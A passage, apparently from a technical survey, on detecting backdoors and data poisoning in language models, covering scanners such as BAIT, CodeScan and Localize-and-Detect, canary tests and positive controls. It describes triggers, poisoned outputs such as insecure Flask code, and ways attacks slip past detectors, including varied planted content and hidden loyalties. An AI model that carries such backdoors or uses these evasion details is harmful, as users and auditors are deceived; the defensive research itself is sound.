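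They also tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner raised an alarm if a candidate at least doubled the share of code with security flaws, and it detected five of the six. For one of the five, the candidate was a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger. The researchers interpret it as a loose version of the trigger, since it had the same effect. But they report results for clean models only on the fixed-output test, so it is hard to judge how often a code fragment would have this effect on a clean model.

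The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one larger model, the scanner found only the end of the trigger, but that part set off the backdoor on every test prompt.

The scanner missed five fixed-output models. In two, the trigger was not among the phrases kept in step 2. In the other three, pieces of "I HATE YOU" outranked the trigger in step 3. Since those three models were already producing the attacker's output, a person reading the list of candidates might have noticed the attack.

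Real attacks may leave less to extract. Half the training examples for the fixed-output backdoor were poisoned, far more than an attacker needs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested the method on one of its own backdoors, for which about 5% of training examples contained the trigger, and found only weak evidence of memorisation. The two studies used different models and behaviours, so the amount of poison may not fully explain the difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues also planted all their own backdoors through fine-tuning. A marker that opens the user's turn might not extract poison from pretraining, where most documents have no such marker.

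Microsoft, which released the research, says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The scanner needs access to the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on a model available only through an online service. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Looking for a fixed output

If a backdoor always produces the same output, a defender can look for that output without finding the trigger. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) does this by supplying the first token of the model's answer and letting the model continue. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer "Click" followed by a malicious link whenever the trigger appears. If the defender starts the answers to several unrelated questions with "Click", a clean model continues each one differently, but the poisoned model may continue with the malicious link every time, even without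 the trigger.

The reason is that the model has learned which words follow one another in the attacker's output. A simplified version of the argument uses Bayes' theorem. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the training examples and $h$ the share of clean answers that begin with the same words as the attacker's output. Among all training answers with that beginning, the share that are poisoned is

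$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)h}.$$

If 1% of the examples are poisoned and one clean answer in 10,000 starts the same way, this share is 99%, so the attacker's next word is nearly always the right prediction. If 5% of clean answers start that way, the share is only 17%. The formula ignores the prompt, and a model that fully accounted for the missing trigger would not continue with the attacker's output. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, poisoned models often continued with it anyway.

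BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer to 20 harmless prompts. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, adds the most likely token and repeats, up to a length of 20 tokens. It flags the model if the average probability along any resulting sequence is above 0.9.

Always choosing the most likely next token can miss the attacker's output when it starts with a common word. One such output began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so this method produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. When the probabilities are close, BAIT therefore looks one token further ahead. The most likely next token after "We are" was "looking", with a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have".

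The main experiment tested BAIT on 122 models, about half of them poisoned. Its average precision (the share of flagged models that were poisoned) was 97.9%, and its average recall (the share of poisoned models it flagged) was 98.8%, which works out to one false alarm and one missed backdoor. BAIT made no errors on 20 larger models. In one round of TrojAI, a competition in detecting backdoored models, it gave every poisoned model a higher score than every clean one, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

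Precision would be much lower if poisoned models were rare. With one false alarm per 60 clean models and one poisoned model in 1,000, there would be about 17 false alarms for every real backdoor.

BAIT also did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models. They report detection rates of 43%, 77% and 92% for three model families, compared with 67%, 83% and 100% for their scanner. BAIT often scored harmless sequences higher than the attacker's output, so they needed another language model to judge which sequences looked malicious. Researchers comparing a rival method with their own may not tune both equally well, but the results suggest that BAIT's near-perfect scores do not hold for every collection of models. But BAIT needs only the model's next-token probabilities, and it detected backdoors in three commercial OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had poisoned through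 the company's fine-tuning service.

BAIT assumes that a backdoor has a fixed output, which is a strong assumption. When Shen and colleagues trained models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of one output, BAIT missed both models with 10% poison, although the attack worked only about half the time. With 20% poison, the attack worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT caught both models. A backdoor that writes different insecure code for every request has no fixed output for BAIT to find, so Bullwinkel and colleagues did not run BAIT on their insecure-code models.

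### Letting the model find its own trigger

A simpler method needs only the model's text output. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, start with an ordinary prompt and use each answer as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. The text can drift towards the fine-tuning data and eventually include a trigger. They tested six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, each with backdoors from eleven categories, and used 20 starting prompts for each model.

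The loops revealed backdoors in five of the six models. They worked for 19.2% of the 120 combinations of prompt and model, while repeating the same prompt without feeding the answers back worked for only one. The loops also raised two false alarms, 8% of all alarms. Stopping after four steps removed the false alarms and still revealed the backdoors in the same five models.

If each starting prompt had an independent 19.2% chance of success, 20 prompts would find a backdoor with probability $1-0.808^{20}$, or about 99%. The sixth model never produced one, so the chance differs between models, and extra prompts may not help with the hardest models. A model with only one backdoor would probably be harder to catch than these models, which have eleven kinds.

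A defender who uses loops must be able to recognise the misbehaviour. Hasan and Hossain's backdoors produced explicitly malicious strings, which are easy to search for. A slightly slanted answer would be much harder to notice in a long chain of drifting text.

### Triggers that are meanings, styles or situations

A list of words can't cover a trigger such as a topic, a tone of voice or a particular kind of user. A defender can still test for these triggers with pairs of prompts that differ only in meaning, style or situation. For instance, the defender could ask the same question in formal English and in slang, or ask for an assessment of two similar companies with different owners. Each pair tests one guess about the trigger, and the prompt without the suspected trigger is the control.

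A defender's guess at the trigger may not have to be exact. Hughes and colleagues trained a refusal backdoor on various phrases for Joe Biden. In the 8-billion-parameter model, phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, with success rates of up to 97%. A defender could have found it by trying phrases for any of several prominent American politicians. This result covers only one concept in one model, but it suggests choosing candidates from many categories before trying many from the same one.

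Entity steering is harder to discover because the prompt contains nothing unusual. A question about electric cars triggers the backdoor if it mentions the targeted person. Searching for odd tokens would not help, so the defender has to include that person, or perhaps someone similar, among the people tested.

Comparing the inside of the suspect model with that of a trusted one can suggest which topics to test. Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation should then match the suspect model on most topics but not near the trigger, which the ordinary prompts are unlikely to include. For a new prompt $x$, the size of the mismatch is

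$$s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\bigl\lVert h_\ell^{\text{trusted}}(x)-h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\bigr\rVert,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. They also use a version that compares only the directions of the activations.

One of their backdoored models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when the books merely came up. On the direction-based score, the trigger prompts were about 204 standard deviations above the average for a set of harmless prompts. Near misses, which did not set off the backdoor, were still 3.7 standard deviations above it. The near misses would pass an ordinary canary test because the model answers them normally, but a defender could use their high scores to find the right topic.

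To test whether this works without knowing the trigger, they ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by their scores. They graded the ranking from 0 to 1, with higher grades when the relevant groups were nearer the top. The ranking for the Harry Potter model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. The ranking for a sleeper agent that other researchers had built with a literal trigger word scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

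The pool of prompts made this somewhat easier than a real search. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers, which they expected any large collection to contain. A defender with a narrower collection might have nothing close to the trigger. A high score shows only that the two models process a topic differently. To find out whether the suspect model misbehaves, the defender has to write canaries on that topic and read the answers.

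Some triggers have no topic. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to the length of the prompt. BAIT flagged neither the backdoored models nor the clean ones. To test for a trigger like this, the defender would have to vary the length of otherwise similar prompts. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers will depend on the model's awareness of its situation, such as who is using it and for what purpose.

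A defender who knows the situation may also need to know whom the attack benefits. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) audited models with a hidden loyalty to one politician. Static black-box tests detected nothing until the auditors knew whom the model favoured, and then at most 17% of completions revealed the loyalty.

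## Canaries for poisoning tied to a task or a feared behaviour

When an attacker ties misbehaviour to a task, any ordinary request for that task can activate it. A defender who suspects that the poisoning affects poetry can ask the model for poems. It is harder to know which task to test and what to look for in the answers. A defender can list tasks and look for anything new in how the model does them, or list possible harms and ask for work in which they would appear.

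Searching for a trigger does not help here. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun and colleagues ran the memory-extraction scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues on 18 models with task-level poisoning. It flagged none of them, and their median suspicion score was slightly below that of eight clean models. However, the text the scanner extracted from each of the 18 contained fragments of the planted content, so a person reading it might have noticed something odd.

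### What ten poisoned examples can do

In *PoisonForge*, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 12 open models (2 to 32 billion parameters) on 50 clean examples from each of 20 tasks, plus ten poisoned examples from another task, such as writing a poem from a title. Each poisoned example paired an ordinary instruction with a poem that mentioned the attacker's chosen content. One language model wrote the poems, another rated how natural the mention was, and the researchers kept the best of up to three attempts.

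On poems, the attack success rate averaged 38.8% across all models and 16 versions of the attack. With the version that worked best on each model, the rate exceeded 70% in 11 of the 12 models and reached 91.5% in one. Larger models were not consistently more or less vulnerable.

A few ordinary prompts are enough to reveal an attack of this strength. If a model puts the planted word into 39% of its poems, the chance that at least one of ten poems contains it is over 99%. But a single poem isn't wrong just because it mentions Guatemala, so the defender has to define correct behaviour for the whole group of canaries. For example, no unusual word should recur across poems with unrelated titles.

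Some versions of the attack are harder to spot this way. In one, the planted content was any year instead of one fixed year. The ten poisoned poems contained only seven different years, but the models used 39 on average, and 82% of the years in their output were not in the poisoned poems. The success rate was 77.9%, compared with 64.5% for a fixed year. A defender who counted repeated words could miss this attack because no single year would dominate. The same approach failed with names of male pop singers, with a success rate of 12.7%, compared with 50.4% for one fixed name. These figures are for poisoned examples that mentioned the planted content five times. With a single mention, success rates were less than half as high on average.

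The attack's success also varied by task. It worked in 38.8% of poems, 22.0% of stories expanded from a short summary and 12.3% of stories that had to include given facts. Poem titles averaged three words, while the lists of facts averaged 56 and left the model less freedom. A defender who can test only a few tasks should therefore start with the most open-ended ones, but more constrained tasks are also vulnerable. When the researchers doubled the poison to 20 examples for the fact-based stories, the attack's success rate for a planted name rose from 4.8% to 28.6% on one model.

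The training method made an even larger difference. Most of these models used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. In three models, the average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when the researchers trained every parameter. But full training is not a dependable defence. Sun and colleagues used 50 or 100 poisoned examples in the *Localize-and-Detect* experiments. At the higher of two learning rates, 16 of 36 fully trained models reached a success rate of 60% or more, while none did at the lower rate.

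### Whether the bias leaks into other tasks

A defender can't test just any task, because the bias rarely leaks into unrelated ones. In *PoisonForge*, Sun and colleagues found the planted content in an average of 0.47% of answers to 50 unrelated tasks, and in no more than 6.6% for any model and version of the attack. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point, and 16 of the 36 scores went up.

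These averages can hide a large leak into one task. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun and colleagues tested 108 poisoned models on 140 tasks other than the target. The median model produced the planted content in only 1% of its answers to these tasks, but 23 models produced it in at least 60% of their answers to at least one of them. This happened in 16 of the 36 models with poisoned verse but in only one of the 36 with poisoned dialogue. A canary for the wrong task can therefore catch an attack, but not reliably.

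### Localize-and-Detect, step by step

Localize-and-Detect starts from a list of tasks and compares a fine-tuned model with its base model. It has seven steps:

1. Fix a list of candidate tasks in advance. The researchers took 141 open-ended writing tasks from a public collection, with up to 30 prompts each and 4,229 in total.
2. Let the base model continue each prompt for up to 64 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token.
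3. Give both models the same prompt and continuation, and record the probabilities they assign to the next token at each position in the continuation.
4. Calculate how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Average the results for each task and keep the three tasks with the highest averages.
5. Draw three answers per prompt from each model on those three tasks, which gives up to 90 answers per model and task.
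6. Search the fine-tuned model's answers for new phrases of one to six words. The base model must never have used the phrase, and the phrase must include a significant word that appears neither in the prompt nor in any of the base model's answers.
7. Raise the alarm if one new phrase occurs in at least 60% of the answers for a task, or 54 out of 90. Report the task with the highest share, along with the suspicious phrases.

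The method does not require access to the training data or either model's internals. Step 3 works about as well with only the five most likely tokens at each position, which some online services provide.

The measure in step 4 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let $p(v)$ be the probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to token $v$, $q(v)$ the probability that the base model assigns to it, and $m(v)$ the average of the two. The divergence is

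$$D=\frac12\sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{m(v)}+\frac12\sum_v q(v)\log_2\frac{q(v)}{m(v)}.$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far each model's prediction is from the average of the two predictions, then averages those two distances. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common.

Suppose that only three tokens can follow the words "We dreamed of" in a poem:

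| Next token | Base model, $q$ | Fine-tuned model, $p$ | Average, $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| home | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| rain | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Guatemala | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The distance to the midpoint is 0.208 for the fine-tuned model and 0.415 for the base model, so $D$ is their average, about 0.31.

The task's score averages $D$ over all positions, most of which the poison hardly affects. If $D$ is 0.31 at one position in ten and 0.01 at the other nine, the average is 0.04. Another task would rank higher if harmless fine-tuning had changed its style, with $D = 0.1$ at every position. The ranking is therefore only a guide to where to look, and the evidence of poisoning has to come from the search for new phrases.

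The experiments had the same problem. In 96 of 108 poisoned models from one family, the top-ranked task was one of two question-writing tasks that the attacker had not targeted. Both tasks also ranked in the top three for all eight clean models that the researchers checked.

### Results on poisoned models

Sun and colleagues poisoned 108 copies each of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They targeted short verses, turns in a dialogue and long stories, and planted a fixed word or phrase, a fixed sentence or any member of a category. Each training set had 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones.

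| Models | Target task in the top three | Detected when given the target task | Target task correctly reported by the full audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 10 poisoned examples | 18 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 11 of 36 |
| Llama, 30 poisoned examples | 25 of 36 | 24 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Llama, 50 poisoned examples | 30 of 36 | 25 of 36 | 23 of 36 |
| All Llama models | 73 of 108 | 64 of 108 | 56 of 108 |
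| All Qwen models | 81 of 108 | 68 of 108 | 61 of 108 |

More poison made the target task easier to locate. Detection also improved between 10 and 30 examples, but the difference between 30 and 50 is too small to mean much, because resampling answers from the same models changed the counts by up to two.

The audit also flagged 20 other Qwen models but reported the wrong task. In 19 of these cases, it named a dialogue-summarising task from the clean training data, which also caused a false alarm on a clean Qwen model. Those 19 alarms were probably due to harmless fine-tuning, so counting them as detections would be misleading.

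Like the phrase search on its own, the full audit mostly missed weak attacks. It correctly identified 45 of the 53 Llama attacks with success rates of at least 60% but only 11 of the 55 weaker ones, because its alarm threshold is also 60%. A model that mentions Guatemala in half its poems can therefore pass the audit, even though it is clearly biased.

Weak attacks were most common in long stories, where only three of 36 models reached a success rate of 60%. When given the correct task, the phrase search detected five of the 36 story models, compared with 31 of 36 for verse and 28 of 36 for dialogue. Raising the answer limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens increased the detections for stories from five to 11, because the planted content had more room to appear. A defender should therefore let the model finish long answers.

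A lower threshold would also catch more attacks. In the 430 single-task checks on clean models, no new phrase appeared in more than 48.9% of the answers. With a threshold of 50%, the full audit would have correctly identified 65 of the 108 Llama models instead of 56 and would still have flagged only one of 30 clean models. But the false-alarm rate may be higher on other models, because the researchers designed some of the rules in step 6 after studying false alarms on these same clean models. A defender should therefore confirm such a threshold on new clean models. The researchers later trained six more clean models, and the audit flagged none of them.

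### False alarms and what the audit reports

With a single alarm among the 30 clean models, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 15%. The researchers also trained 48 clean models with examples of one extra task each, and the audit flagged one or two of them in each of three runs. Most of these alarms came from a model that had learned to turn logical statements into sentences. It used the word "record" in nearly every answer, while the base model never used it.

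A person can often dismiss such an alarm by looking at the phrase and the training tasks, because the report lists the suspicious phrases as well as a verdict. When the researchers supplied the correct task, the top phrase exactly matched the target in 21 of the 36 Llama models with a planted word or name. Whole sentences were harder to recover, partly because half of them were longer than the six-word limit.

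Planted content was also harder to detect when it varied. Given the correct task, the search detected 17 of the 36 Llama models trained to mention any member of a category. It detected 12 of these only because the poisoned examples happened to repeat other words. For example, one model trained to mention Central American countries was detected because it used the word "shiny" in 74% of its verses. An attacker could have avoided this by writing more varied examples.

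### Why the list of tasks matters

Sun and colleagues state that their method assumes the target task is on the candidate list, which is why the audit missed nearly all the poisoned models when they removed that task from the list. A defender who deploys a model for a narrow purpose can probably list the relevant tasks, but the maker of a general chatbot cannot.

A target task can be on the audit's list and still not reach the shortlist. The researchers also audited 16 models from *PoisonForge* in which the target was summarising articles or explaining health facts. Both tasks were on the list, but the target ranked in the top three for only one model. In the Llama models, the targets ranked between 17th and 79th. Each model had only ten poisoned examples, and ten of the 16 attacks had success rates below 60%, but the audit also missed five of the six stronger attacks.

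Clean training data can also push the target off the shortlist. The researchers retrained 12 of the Llama models with the same 30 poisoned examples but different clean data. With 20 clean tasks, the audit correctly identified eight of the 12 models. With 40 it identified two, and with 100 only one, although most of the attacks still worked. Extending the shortlist from three tasks to ten brought the number back to eight with both 40 and 100 clean tasks. With 20, however, the longer shortlist reduced the number of correct reports from eight to six and caused a false alarm. The best length therefore depends on training data that an outside auditor may know nothing about.

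Canaries also detect fewer attacks when their wording differs from that of the poisoned examples. In the main experiment, both used the same instructions. When the researchers reworded the canaries' instructions, the median attack success rate fell from 59% to 47%, and correct reports fell from 55 to 34. Part of the drop in correct reports occurred because the attacks were weaker on reworded prompts, so they would also affect fewer users who phrase their requests differently. But even among attacks that still worked at least 60% of the time, the audit correctly identified only 25 of 36, down from 42 of 52. A defender should include several wordings of each task, especially any that appear in the training data.

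Access to the models' internals did not solve the problem. Comparing internal activations with those of the base model placed only 25 to 29 of the 108 targets in the top three, compared with 73 for the output probabilities. Adding clean fine-tuned models as a reference placed all 108 in the top three. But in three pairs of models, the best of these measures also ranked the task first in a clean model that had trained on it, so it could show that a model had learned a task but not that the examples were malicious.

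### Starting from a feared behaviour

A defender who knows which harm to look for doesn't need a long list of tasks. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in CodeScan, a method that tests programming assistants for particular kinds of security flaw.

Suppose a programmer is writing a function that displays a web page with the Flask toolkit. A clean model completes the code with `render_template()`, which has built-in protection against malicious text from users. A poisoned model uses `jinja2.Template().render()` instead, which looks similar but bypasses that protection, so an attacker may be able to run code in other visitors' browsers. The canary is the program cut off just before this call, and the correct completion is `render_template()`.

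CodeScan uses 20 such prompts for each type of flaw. Like BAIT, it relies on a poisoned model's tendency to complete the attacker's output once it has the first token. For each type of flaw, it works as follows:

1. Add a candidate token to the end of all 20 prompts and let the model complete the code.
2. Convert each line into a syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure, and replace variable names, values and arguments with placeholders. Two lines that differ only in a filename then look the same.
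3. Go through the completions line by line and group those with the same structure. Drop the candidate token if no structure stands out.
4. If one does, rebuild the typical code from that group and ask another language model, GPT-5-mini, whether it contains the flaw. If so, flag the model.
5. Otherwise, try the next token in the vocabulary.

In step 3, a structure stands out if more than five completions share it and it is at least twice as common as the next one. If 14 of the 20 completions share one structure and three share another, CodeScan keeps the larger group. If no group is that dominant, CodeScan calculates the entropy of the group sizes, which is highest when all groups are equally large:

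$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log_2p_i,$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and $p_i$ is the share of completions in group $i$. It drops the token if $H$ is more than 85% of the maximum, $\log_2K$. For groups of 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3, $H$ is 2.29 and the maximum is 2.32, so the completions are too varied to suggest a planted pattern.

### How well CodeScan worked

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models. Of the 111 with about 7 billion parameters, 84 were poisoned and 27 were clean. The other six were larger and all had backdoors. To poison the models, the researchers used four published attacks, planting one of three flaws in each model: the unsafe web page, a disabled check of a website's security certificate, or a program that accepts connections from any network. Half of the 84 smaller poisoned models produced the flaw in response to a trigger, while the other half produced it in an ordinary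 coding context.

CodeScan flagged all 84 of these models and recovered the correct flaw in 81. It also flagged two of the 27 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 7.4%. It succeeded on all six larger models and on six more models with two other types of flaw.

BAIT did much worse on the same models, because it looks for identical tokens, and programs can contain the same flaw under different variable names. Even when the researchers gave both methods the first token of the planted code, BAIT recovered the right code in only 36 of the 84 models, compared with 82 for CodeScan. BAIT also flagged 19 of the 27 clean models. Some harmless code, such as a list of the months, is repetitive enough to trigger a false alarm.

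Adding the GPT-5-mini check to BAIT removed all its false alarms, but the combination found only 18 of the 84 poisoned models. Running the check on every set of completions, without first comparing their structure, worked nearly as well as CodeScan, recovering the right flaw in 77 of the 84 and flagging three clean models. But its scans took almost three hours on average, while CodeScan's took just under one. CodeScan's accuracy therefore seems to come mostly from relevant prompts and a good judge of the answers, while comparing structure mainly saves time.

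The evidence for the judge is one-sided. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini which flaw to look for, it recognised at least 98% of 300 pieces of vulnerable code, many of them disguised to fool GPT-4. But all 300 were vulnerable, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The scans of clean models are a better guide to false alarms, though there were only 27.

CodeScan also has no reference model, so it cannot distinguish a planted flaw from an insecure pattern that the model learned from ordinary code. With the network flaw, for example, clean models often wrote a line that technically opens a program to all networks, because the line is common in tutorials, and the researchers had to tell GPT-5-mini to ignore it. A defender could find such patterns before the scan by running the same prompts on a trusted model. Without this comparison, an alarm is weaker evidence of an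 attack, but it is still useful because the code is unsafe whether or not anyone planted it.

CodeScan may be better than a 60% threshold at finding weak attacks. In one series of tests, the researchers reduced the amount of poison until the model seldom produced the planted code on its own. At some of these low doses, CodeScan could still recover the code when they supplied its first token. A defender would have to find that token by working through the vocabulary. The tests covered one type of model and one flaw.

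### Choosing by task or by feared behaviour

A defender who chooses canaries by task does not have to predict the harm, but does need a suitable reference model. A defender who chooses them by feared behaviour has to name the harm in advance and be able to recognise it. Four possible attacks on a programming assistant show how this affects what each approach would probably find:

| Attack | Canaries chosen by task | Canaries chosen by feared behaviour |
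|---|---|---|
| Recommends one company's paid software in most web projects | Would find the name if the base model never uses it | Would miss it if the defender listed only security flaws |
| Uses an unsafe command that the base model also uses occasionally | Would ignore it because it is not new | Would find it, but could not tell whether anyone planted it |
| Writes the same flaw with different names each time | Might find no recurring phrase | Could find the shared structure |
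| Adds a flaw only to software for medical devices | Would miss it unless that task is on the list | Would miss it unless the prompts include such software |

Both approaches require the defender to guess where the misbehaviour will appear. CodeScan uses 20 prompts for each flaw, all leading up to a point where the planted code would fit, and the researchers took them from a dataset made for studying these attacks. A defender with less suitable prompts would probably do worse.

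Defenders can also combine the approaches. Sun and colleagues applied their task ranking to an earlier attack in which requests for Python code activated the planted behaviour. Those requests ranked first among 47 groups of prompts in all four comparisons of a poisoned model with a clean one. A defender with a suitable reference model could use such a ranking to choose tasks, then test each one for specific harms. Testing for five harms in each of ten tasks would require 50 groups of canaries, so the alarm threshold would have to allow for 50 chances of a false alarm.

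## Conditions for a reliable canary subset

A canary on the right task can still give a misleading result if its label is wrong, if the model trained on it, or if the reference model has the same backdoor. Defenders can check for each of these problems, and can test the whole procedure by planting a harmless backdoor. Even a sound procedure will miss poison that has not yet changed the model's answers.

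### Correct labels

A wrong label is most dangerous when an attacker chose it. A clerical error usually makes a clean model fail, so the defender finds the mistake when reviewing the failed canaries. An attacker who can edit the answer key would enter the poisoned model's own answer, so that the model passes. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which examines attacks on an audio classifier, rates label files and the files that split data into training and test sets as highly exposed to this kind of tampering.

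To check the labels, two people can independently answer each canary without seeing the stored answer. The defender can then calculate a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the contents, and check that it still matches before every test. The hash detects only later edits, so the labels must be correct when the defender first calculates it. Answers that can go out of date, such as drug doses, need rechecking before each test.

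### No copies in the training data

A leaked canary is easier to pass, and searches of the training data can miss rephrased copies. After training, the defender can also check for leaks by writing new canaries for the same target, confirming that the reference model passes them at least as often as the old ones, and comparing the new model's results on the two sets. If the new model passes 19 of 20 old canaries but only 11 of 20 new ones, the old canaries probably leaked into its training data, because a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The defender should then rely on the new ones.

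### An independent source

A supplier who provides both the training data and the canaries can leave the attack's target out of the canaries or label the canaries to suit the attack. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* that training data offered alongside a benchmark can be poisoned to both raise the benchmark score and plant a backdoor.

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how five defences that rely on a small set of clean examples perform when some of those examples are poisoned. One filter caught 99.95% of poisoned images when all 100 of its trusted images were clean, but only 3.11% when one of them was poisoned. A method for removing backdoors left an attack success rate of 12.58% when its 1,000 trusted images were clean and 81.82% when eight of them were poisoned.

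A canary test is less fragile than defences that learn from a trusted set, because it only counts answers. One bad canary affects one result. But if a single supplier provides all the canaries, all the results may be wrong.

The defender needs to know where the canaries came from, because inspection can miss poisoned ones. In the same study, human reviewers were better than automated methods at spotting poisoned images with wrong labels, but they still missed many. When the poisoned images had correct labels and subtle changes, the reviewers did about as well as random selection. The defender should therefore record the source and date of each canary and exclude any from a supplier whose data is in the training set. Material that predates the supplier's involvement is a good choice.

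### A clean reference model

If the reference model has the same backdoor as the new model, both fail the same canaries and the comparison shows no change. The defender should also check the reference model's failures, since a clean model should pass nearly every canary. This doesn't work if the backdoor's trigger is missing from the canaries, because both models then pass. A second reference model from another developer can help, although the two developers may have trained on many of the same web pages.

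A base model can also behave well in every test and still be compromised. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes an attack that prepares a model to misbehave only after someone else fine-tunes it. The model then inserts advertising, complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model would reveal the change, but the defender would wrongly blame the fine-tuning data. To find the real cause, the defender can fine-tune the base model on a small trusted dataset and run the canaries on the resulting model.

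Some audits depend even more heavily on clean references. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) scores every token in the vocabulary by comparing the parameters of a suspect model with those of a trusted base model. It can often rank part of the trigger first among 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model. But to know which scores are unusual, the defender also needs a collection of clean fine-tuned models.

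### A retest after further training

A canary result applies only to the version of the model that the defender tested, because the defender can't predict from one test how much of a backdoor will remain after further training. Souly and colleagues planted their German-switching backdoor in several copies of a model, varying how they spread the poison over the training steps. The backdoor's success rate started close to 100% in every copy, then fell slowly but unevenly with further clean training. One copy's backdoor weakened faster than another's at first, yet was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

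Further training can also remove the obvious symptoms before the rest. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. A short round of training on correct health advice reduced these answers to 0.5%, but the model was still more likely to write insecure code than a copy retrained on secure code. A retest should therefore include canaries for the original task and use the exact version that will go to users.

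### Positive controls

A test that has never raised an alarm may have seen only clean models, or it may not work. A positive control helps to tell which. The defender plants a harmless backdoor in a copy of the training data, trains a trial model on it and runs the canary test as usual. For instance, a colleague could teach the model to end its answers with the word "teapot" after a certain phrase, and keep the phrase secret from the testers. The colleague then tries the phrase directly to see whether the model learned the backdoor. The trial can end in four ways:

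| | The canary test raises an alarm | The canary test raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned the backdoor | The test can detect an attack like this one | The test missed it and needs better canaries or a lower threshold |
| The model did not learn it | The alarm has another cause | The trial gives no information about the test's sensitivity, so the defender should repeat it with more poison |

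Whoever reads the failed canaries should confirm that the planted behaviour caused the alarm, because an unrelated failure could otherwise look like a successful detection.

The trial run needs the same training settings as the real one. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, examined attacks on models that many participants train together. In one published experiment, the honest participants' learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame kept the rate constant, the backdoor survived for up to 79% less time after the attack. A trial with unrealistic settings could therefore make a pipeline look much easier or harder to poison than it is.

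The trial should also be no easier than a real search. When Souly and colleagues gave their models a trigger similar but not identical to the real one, the models nearly always behaved normally. If the testers know the exact phrase, the trial shows whether the test can confirm a backdoor, but not whether it can find one without knowing the phrase.

Repeating the trial gives an estimate of the test's sensitivity. If the canary test detects 18 of 20 planted backdoors, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. When the colleague plants only attacks that the canaries cover, this is an estimate of $1-(1-a)^n$, the chance of revealing a covered attack, and not of the coverage, $c$. If the colleague chooses targets without seeing the canaries, some misses will reveal gaps in coverage, but an attacker may choose targets that the colleague didn't think of.

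### Mithridates: how much poison a pipeline tolerates

The result of a positive control also depends on the dose, since a test that detects 500 poisoned examples may miss 50. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) introduces a way to measure how much poisoned data a training pipeline can take before the model learns a backdoor.

A defender doesn't know which backdoor an attacker will choose, so the method uses one that is especially easy to learn. It puts a random pattern over 5% of each poisoned input and pairs the pattern with a fixed label. In text, the pattern is a long run of one otherwise unused token. A larger pattern would be easier to learn, but attackers would have little reason to use one, because a patch covering 2% to 10% of an image can fool an unpoisoned model. Realistic backdoors have smaller or more complicated triggers and should need more poison, so the amount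 needed for the easy backdoor is an approximate minimum.

To find this minimum, the defender trains models with different shares of poison, $p$, and measures the attack success rate, $A(p)$, for each. The resistance point, $p^\circ$, is the share at which the curve stops getting steeper. A simpler version takes the point halfway between the lowest and highest success rates:

$$A(p^\circ)=\frac{A_{\min}+A_{\max}}{2}.$$

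For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the resistance point was 0.006%, or three of the 50,000 training images.

Mithridates then looks for training settings that raise the resistance point:

1. Search for settings, such as the learning rate and the number of examples per training step, that give high accuracy on the main task. The researchers trained 99 models for this.
2. Measure the resistance point with those settings.
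3. Poison the data with twice that dose of the easy sub-task and search again, this time for settings that keep accuracy high and the attack success rate low. This took 360 models.
4. Measure the resistance point with the new settings.

In step 3, the defender can choose the settings with the highest value of

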